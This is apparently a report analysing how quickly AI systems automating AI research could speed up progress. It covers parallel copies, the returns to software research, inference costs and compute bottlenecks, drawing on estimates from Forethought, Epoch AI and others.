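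| Workforce | Multiple of 1,000 human researchers, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 6,000 | 420 |
| Dean, early 2027: 300,000 copies at 20 times | 6,000 | 350 |
| Dean's 1,000 chips set up for number: 440,000 copies at 4.5 times | 2,000 | 94 |
| Dean's 1,000 chips set up for speed: 1,000 copies at 135 times | 135 | 135 |

The last two rows use the same hardware. With no penalty, the many slow copies are worth about 15 times as much as the thousand fast ones. At λ = 0.5, the fast copies are worth more, even though they write far fewer tokens. The two are equal when λ is about 0.56. A developer whose copies interfere with each other's work should therefore favor speed, and Dean expects a shift in that direction in 2028, as extra copies bring diminishing returns.

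Faster copies still have to wait for things that do not speed up with them. Amodei gives a figure of 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world and other software may limit it. Suppose a programmer spends a tenth of the day waiting for tests to finish. An AI that does everything else 30 times as fast, but waits just as long for the tests, finishes the day's work less than eight times as fast. It can start another task while it waits, which increases total output but does not finish the first task any sooner.

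No research staff has grown 200-fold overnight, so any value of λ for such a change must be extrapolated from much smaller increases. A staff of copies may also differ from a human one in ways that raise or lower λ. Choosing a λ of 1 instead of 0.5 changes OpenBrain's workforce by a factor of 14, which is about as large as the uncertainty in many of the hardware estimates. Even the lower value would mean a very large increase in labour.

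Increasing labour speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a guess that making a developer's staff about five times as fast would only double its rate of progress.

### What copies share

Copies have advantages over human hires beyond their number. A company that hires another thousand engineers has to wait while they learn how its systems work, whereas a new copy starts with every skill the original has. A developer can also duplicate a copy partway through a job. If one copy has spent a day reading a large program, the developer can save its record of the text and start fifty more copies that are already familiar with the program. An hour later, the developer can switch them off and give the chips to a different team.

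Copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn. Running a model leaves its parameters unchanged, so a discovery made by one copy doesn't reach the others by itself. The copy can write the discovery down for them to read, which takes up some of their memory and time, or the developer can include it in the next round of training, so that every new copy starts with it. Human organisations have no equivalent to this second method, since a teacher has to teach each class separately. If it works well, λ could be higher for copies than for people, because copies would spend less of their effort explaining things to each other.

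The disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to think alike. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was worried about power and whose values those minds would have, but having so few distinct minds is also a problem for research. People who disagree about which ideas are promising will try different ones, while a thousand copies may all try the same one first. If the model has a blind spot, a copy assigned to check the work will probably have it too.

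Suppose a developer asks a million copies to estimate how well a new design will perform and averages their answers. If the copies' errors were independent, they would almost cancel out. But if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average is, by a standard statistical formula, only about as accurate as that of ten independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about as accurate as that of two. These correlations are invented, but any positive correlation limits how much accuracy a developer can gain by adding copies.

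The ceiling applies to judgement more than to labour. If there are 10,000 separate bugs to fix, it hardly matters that the copies fixing them think alike. Developers can also make copies differ by giving them different instructions, assigning each a different hypothesis or mixing models from several training runs. Even identical copies produce varied answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. Davidson cites the gain from picking the best of 100 solutions to a maths problem. That gain depends on this variety and on being able to recognise the best solution, which is easier in maths than in deciding what to research.

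### If the first copies are expensive to run

The first human-level systems may need far more than ten tokens per second to keep up with a person. Models now solve many hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also take up chip time. If each of the 8 million copies in the illustration had to write 100 times as many tokens to do the same work, the chips would support the equivalent of 80,000 people.

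Toby Ord argued in 2025 that inference costs would be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reasoning and replies to it. Developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Ord holds that this works mostly by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, so the benefit depends on paying for those outputs. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every task.

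Ord also thinks that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. OpenAI had published a chart of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% when the model used 100 times as much computation to answer, but only from about 33% to about 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

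Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. It treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because the figure comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since. The cost of an existing ability also falls quickly, because developers train small models to imitate large ones, get models to reason more briefly, improve the software that runs them and buy better chips.

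The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI puts the general trend, very roughly, at a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled a large set of prices for running benchmarks and also found that the price of a given level of performance fell very fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

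These trends may overstate the abilities of the small models that produce much of the saving. Models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem to fail more easily on other tasks, and models below a certain size probably cannot handle varied work at all.

If the trend did hold, a human-level AI that was 100 times too expensive to use widely would become affordable in two to three years. That would be a long delay compared with a takeoff expected to last months. The developer might shorten it by using its few expensive copies to reduce their own running costs, a well-defined engineering problem of the kind that AI systems already handle well.

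Current models give little sign of starting so far behind. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models do tasks of that length for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that the bills have grown because the tasks have become larger. An AI that costs ten times as much for a ten-hour job as for a one-hour job is no more expensive relative to a person, who would also charge ten times as much.

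At that length, half of the attempts fail. If a developer could recognise failures at no cost and try again, the average cost of a success would double, but still be only about 6% of the human cost. Checking is rarely free, though, and for difficult research it may take a skilled person hours. Running costs therefore seem unlikely to limit the number of copies much if human-level AI comes from steady improvement of the present kind. They would limit it much more if a developer reached human level early by using enormous amounts of computation on each problem, because its chips might then support only thousands of human equivalents for the first year or two.

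## How copies doing AI research could speed up progress

Many copies of an AI working on AI research would make that research faster. Progress would keep accelerating only if the research also led to more copies or better ones, which is possible without new chips. For example, if the copies find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is called recursive self-improvement. If it makes progress accelerate through better algorithms and data alone, with the number of chips fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

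Each improvement is likely to be harder to find than the one before, which works against the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the two effects with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

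Now suppose the work needed for each doubling grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Each takes three quarters as long as the last, so in theory an infinite number of them fit into eight months, though some physical limit would end the series first. If the work exactly doubles each time, which is the case between these two, it grows as fast as the staff and every doubling takes two months.

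### The growth equation

Economists use an equation of this kind for research in general:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, measured by how much AI labour a fixed set of chips can supply. L is the amount of research labour, and λ is the parallelisation penalty, which makes a doubled staff less than twice as productive. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 1, for example, doubling A halves the rate of improvement if L stays the same. The constant c sets the overall pace.

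While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once copies do all of it on a fixed set of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is larger than β. The ratio of the two is called the returns to software research:

r = λ / β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers can measure r before any automation, because it is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If total research has been doubling every two years and software every year, r is 2.

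Each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if copies don't get in each other's way (λ = 1) and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time until software is 1,000 times as good | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | 18 years | never ends |
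| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months | never ends |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months | 14 months |

With r at 1.2, this is by definition a software intelligence explosion, but it takes about two years to make software 1,000 times as good, and the whole series takes three years. That is too slow for a hard takeoff. Even with r at 2, the series takes more than a year. Duplicated work would slow it further. If λ is 0.5, the series takes 71 months instead of 37 with r at 1.2, and 25 months instead of 14 with r at 2.

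The length of the first doubling matters as much as r, because every other time in the table scales with it. Eth and Davidson consider a first doubling of one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. The explosive case in the table, with r at 2 and a first doubling of four months, improves software only 16-fold in that time. With r at 3 and a first doubling of one month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in less than three months. A hard takeoff therefore needs a fast start as well as a high r, but a fast start can bring a burst of progress even if r is too low to sustain it.

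### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of both. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI found a doubling about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that drop. Eth and Davidson settled on six months as a reasonable doubling time for the efficiency of both training and running models.

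Epoch AI had already estimated r in several fields, using the number of researchers as the measure of effort. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimising plans and schedules), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms of all kinds, based on the typical algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. They warn against relying on this estimate.

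They think these figures are too low for modern AI in one respect. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a trained model or giving it better tools. Research also produces abilities that no earlier system had, however much was spent on it. Each of these two effects might double r, so they estimate that r for recent AI research as a whole is between 1 and 4.

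That estimate comes from a period in which researchers had more computing power every year, which may explain some of the progress. More chips allow more experiments. They also allow training at new scales, where nobody has yet looked for good algorithms, so there are always some easy discoveries left. If the number of chips were fixed, the easy discoveries might run out. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, and concluded that a software intelligence explosion was reasonably likely but far from certain.

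The break-even point is in the middle of the range, so the range doesn't settle the question, and the underlying data are weak. Counts of researchers don't capture changes in their quality or tools. Computer vision, the field with the best data, is also fairly different from the research that language models would do on themselves.

The value of r must eventually fall to zero, because hardware limits how good software can get. No software could make a pocket calculator think like a scientist, for example. Eth and Davidson argue that the first AI able to automate research is probably far from that limit, since humans are just the first species clever enough to do science and AI still uses much more computation to learn than people seem to. They add that if such an AI arrives soon, researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements, which makes an explosion more likely.

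### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this reasoning into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then ask how much this would speed up software progress, whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, and how far it could go.

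Estimates of how much 900 times the labour would speed up AI research are far below 900 times. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed, on average, that overall AI progress would be about 5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of overall progress, which implies that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the survey asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments, the answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI might already have made the easiest improvements.

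Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and goes through five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
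| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy improvements are gone by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

The result is a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On this estimate, the chance that progress accelerates at first is about 60%. Davidson and Houlden based the adjustment for capability on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Leaving this adjustment out would halve the median to about 0.6, since the later adjustments are roughly proportional, and progress would then slow from the start.

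They also give a separate estimate of r that ignores capability and counts only how efficiently models run. It falls between 1 and 2, which they take as a sign that r may well be above 1 even then. But this estimate omits the last three adjustments in the table, which together cut r from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary copies a more capable one is worth.

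Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software could improve by comparing AI with people. They suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient, with a range of 100 to a million times to allow for uncertainty. AI should also be able to learn more efficiently than people, because people do not live long enough to take in as much data as a brain of that size could use, much of what they study is irrelevant to their work, and evolution could build only with living cells. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these further gains could multiply training efficiency by another 10,000 to 10 billion.

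Software could therefore become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reached the limit. The effective compute used in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that gain would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the range involves a lot of guesswork.

In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows down once r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half of them. Even an explosion therefore slows down before software reaches the limit. The steady decline in r is an assumption, and r could instead collapse early or stay high until software is close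 to the limit.

After running the model many times with random inputs, they reached these estimates:

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year's gains from software and hardware together. Because the chips are fixed, all the gains have to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first version of ChatGPT.

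Much of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up and would remain without an explosion. If software progress became 8 times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. If r were 0.7, progress would slow over the year but, ignoring the limits, still add up to about two years of overall progress. The pace changes slowly in this model because research also depends on scarce computing power, so doubling the number of copies speeds it up by only about 23%. Even with r at 2.5, software has to double about five times before its growth becomes twice as fast. Acceleration matters more for the 20% chance of ten years' progress, which usually requires both a high r and very distant limits.

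The forecast leaves out new chips, which developers would presumably keep buying and which would shorten a takeoff. It also leaves out pauses for people to understand what the copies have done, check that it is safe or take legal advice, which would lengthen one. In another version of the model, weaker AI gradually speeds up research before full automation, and r starts higher and the limits are more distant. The chance of three years' progress in one year remains about 60% in this version, and the chance of ten years' progress rises to about 30%.

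Davidson and Houlden expect that even three years of progress, starting from AI that matches top human experts in AI research, would produce systems far better than people in many fields. If so, their estimates favour a takeoff of roughly a year over one of weeks or decades, with large margins on both sides. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates about 18 months if developers do not slow down out of caution. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a faster explosion, and Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20% chance to an even faster one. At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

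### Cheaper copies and more capable copies

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against counting a more capable copy as some number of ordinary ones, as this report has done so far. If quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. There may be no such number, because some tasks are too hard for any of the students.

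Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much useful work a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. These terms differ from everyday usage. An AI that starts writing better code with the same computing power has become more efficient, but its capability rises only when it can take over a task that previously needed a person.

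Each kind of improvement is limited by the other. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI that can do half of their tasks, making the AI so cheap that its labour is practically unlimited lets all the people move to the remaining half, but that half still limits progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, total research output can rise at most sixfold. If the AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

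Now suppose the AI can do almost everything, but the laboratory's chips can supply only as much labour as 9,000 people. Total output cannot exceed that of 10,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI learns, because all the tasks must share the same computing power. Only greater efficiency adds to the supply of AI labour, much as population growth adds to the supply of human labour.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires r to be above 1 for efficiency and for capability separately. To estimate r for efficiency, Tadepalli combined several measures of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. They imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at the leading laboratories has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. Comparing the two growth rates gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

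Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. In METR's data, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting r for capability is 3.45.

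These central estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 49% of 200,000 random draws, both values were above 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli does not regard the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the lower value is more robust, since it held in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together, but estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

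This result weakens the usual picture of an explosion, in which rapid progress follows once AI is clever enough to do research. In Tadepalli's calculation, AI is learning new research tasks quickly, but it is uncertain whether it will become cheap enough to do them on a large enough scale. The high figure for capability, however, assumes that longer tasks are harder. A researcher may take only a minute to decide which of two projects to drop, and AI could remain bad at such decisions long after it can write a month's worth of code.

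The model also leaves some work for people at every stage, so it describes the approach to human-level AI better than the period after it. It omits computing power for experiments. If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to research, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at one task. The AI Futures Project, however, treats such superhuman judgement as one of the main forces behind a fast takeoff.

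### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI systems already do some AI research, so the loop exists in a weak form. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop was strong enough to continue on its own. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. AI need not do all the research for this to happen, and full automation would not guarantee it, although Good assumed it would.

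They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Historically, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has added about 4.5 points to the score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1, so each doubling of efficiency must double research effort to produce the next one. The threshold is therefore an increase in research effort of about 15% per point, which compounds to a doubling over 4.5 points.

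Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's models to estimate how much each point raises productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in programmers' productivity from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. The true figure is likely to be below 9%, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and research also depends on things other than their labour.

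The loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, but the calculation is too rough to be sure. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doing very little research to doing a good deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the most recent eight points, each would have added about 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress, including improvements made after the main training run, that range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Using the 10-fold figure would lower the threshold to about 7% per point. Counting the computing power that laboratories have recently devoted to running AI researchers would raise it again, since the same progress would then have taken more effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and could soon become self-sustaining.

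Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. AI is likely to be most useful for improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. If that program already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Or suppose that two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that one almost to nothing would still only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It would look like the beginning of an explosion, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

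The acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and this skill may improve along with programming and mathematics while skills that are harder to test lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce systems that optimise code and prove theorems far better than any person but run a business badly. AI research would then be moving very fast, but it would not yet have produced superintelligence.

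## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it and measuring the result, which takes computing power. A million copies could propose far more ideas than a human staff, but they wouldn't add any chips for testing those ideas, and running the copies would take up some of the existing chips. The copies could plan their experiments better and waste fewer of them. But once they were using the chips as efficiently as they could, progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run, and it would slow as good ideas became harder to find.

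Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and that final training runs used the rest.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists use a production function to describe how much output two inputs yield together. For AI research, it can take this form:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 before the copies arrive. The weight on compute is α, which lies between 0 and 1. The number ρ sets how well extra labour makes up for a shortage of compute, and determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). This elasticity is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and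 a developer can manage with little of one if it has plenty of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back.

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains, so Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ). The table shows the results for α = 0.5, the value Davidson uses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

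| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 2 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |

An unlimited number of researchers would only double the pace of progress if ρ is −1, but could speed it up 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, which is easily enough to allow a hard takeoff.

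The weight α matters about as much as ρ. If a company divides its research budget efficiently between compute and labour, α equals the share spent on compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this share is between 59% and 75% at the leading laboratories. Raising α from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, 1,000 times the labour would make research only 10 times as fast instead of 32.

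Fixed compute also makes a software intelligence explosion less likely when there is no ceiling. With α at two thirds and ρ at 0, doubling the research effort takes eight times as much labour from the copies, so the returns to software research, r, are a third of their value with growing compute. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an r of just under 1 with growing compute and about 0.3 with fixed compute. Their higher estimates, which use counts of published papers, are also below the threshold of 1 with fixed compute.

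### Two ways to read the laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' time, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that shift indicates how easily compute can stand in for people.

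When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in plain arithmetic operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling on the speed-up. With α = 0.5, 1,000 times the labour would speed up research about 330-fold.

They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with them.

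The answers differ because operations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows 100-fold, an experiment at 1% of the size of that run costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If research depends on the number of operations, the company has bought much more of an input as its price fell, as companies do when one input can replace another. If research depends on large experiments, the company has kept buying them as their price rose, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

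Adding the size of training runs to the statistical analysis completely changed the estimate, which suggests that large experiments matter. If only operations mattered, the estimate should have stayed the same. But this analysis also has the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure.

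The 90% estimate for OpenAI's experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, far from one to three. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The result for plain operations isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies that compute and labor are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

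### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit a software intelligence explosion, but he expects this only in its late stages. One of his reasons is that the evidence for low ceilings comes from other industries. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and the critics he answers used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing that would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, but AI copies could change it by a factor of thousands.

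He is right to distrust them. In the table, doubling the labour speeds up research by between 1.33 and 1.41 times for every value of ρ, so it is hard to tell from data in such a narrow range whether the ceiling is 2 or there is no ceiling. But the uncertainty goes in both directions, and the true ceiling for AI research could also be lower than the one for manufacturing.

Davidson adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. This may be because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need years for this, but copies that think quickly might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems plausible for work such as planning and programming, but new research methods may need testing, and the tests would run on the same scarce chips.

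The industrial estimates also cover only the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. No company has tried this, but their median guess was six times. That is above the ceiling of 4 at ρ = −0.5, so if that guess is right, ρ must be higher than −0.5.

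**Smaller experiments.** If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the same answer as a full-size test, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many tests. Developers already use small tests to predict large results, so to add to the speed-up, copies would have to become better at this than people. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed benefit from small tests doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

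Davidson uses the past decade as evidence that small tests are good enough. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments could be run close to the largest size. If progress had depended on those experiments, he argues, it should have slowed down, but it did not. However, much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves, which weakens the argument. Researchers have also found that small tests can mislead. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

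**Better choice of experiments.** With plenty of labour, a developer could examine every proposal at length, look for bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as it begins to fail. Davidson considers what unlimited, superhuman labour could achieve this way, and finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. This range assumes that α is 0.5. If α is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12.

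Agents in 2026 are still far from demonstrating what Davidson has in mind. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human contributors kept producing results for longer. Better agents might keep finding improvements for longer, so the test does not establish the limit on what agents could achieve.

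When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection that computing power limits the speed-up, because the number of experiments would grow along with the labour. But suppose a developer's largest training run takes a month, and better software cuts it to two weeks. The developer will probably use the saving to train a more capable model, which again takes a month. An experiment at 1% of the new model's size then uses as much computing power as one at 1% of the old model's size did, so the chips can run no more of them. Davidson's argument therefore works only if the copies can keep learning from models of today's ability, without needing new experiments on every generation.

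Davidson mentions that, in the extreme, labour could in principle replace compute entirely, because enough copies could work through an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He does not consider this practical. On a fixed set of chips it would not work, since running the copies would take far more computation than running the experiment.

Even in more realistic cases, the production function omits the computing power that labour uses, although AI copies and experiments compete for the same chips. Tadepalli leaves the question of how best to divide the chips between them to later work.

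If ρ is in Davidson's preferred range, the ceiling would have little effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. In the table, 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. A threefold difference in pace can turn a four-month takeoff into a year-long one.

### Progress that appears only at scale

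Even a correct, fully tested idea can do little good without more chips if it helps only very large models. Training compute then limits progress as well as experiment compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributed about a fifth of that progress to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The rest would then have come from many other improvements.

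Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those improvements by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made the models only about 8 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for other changes, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

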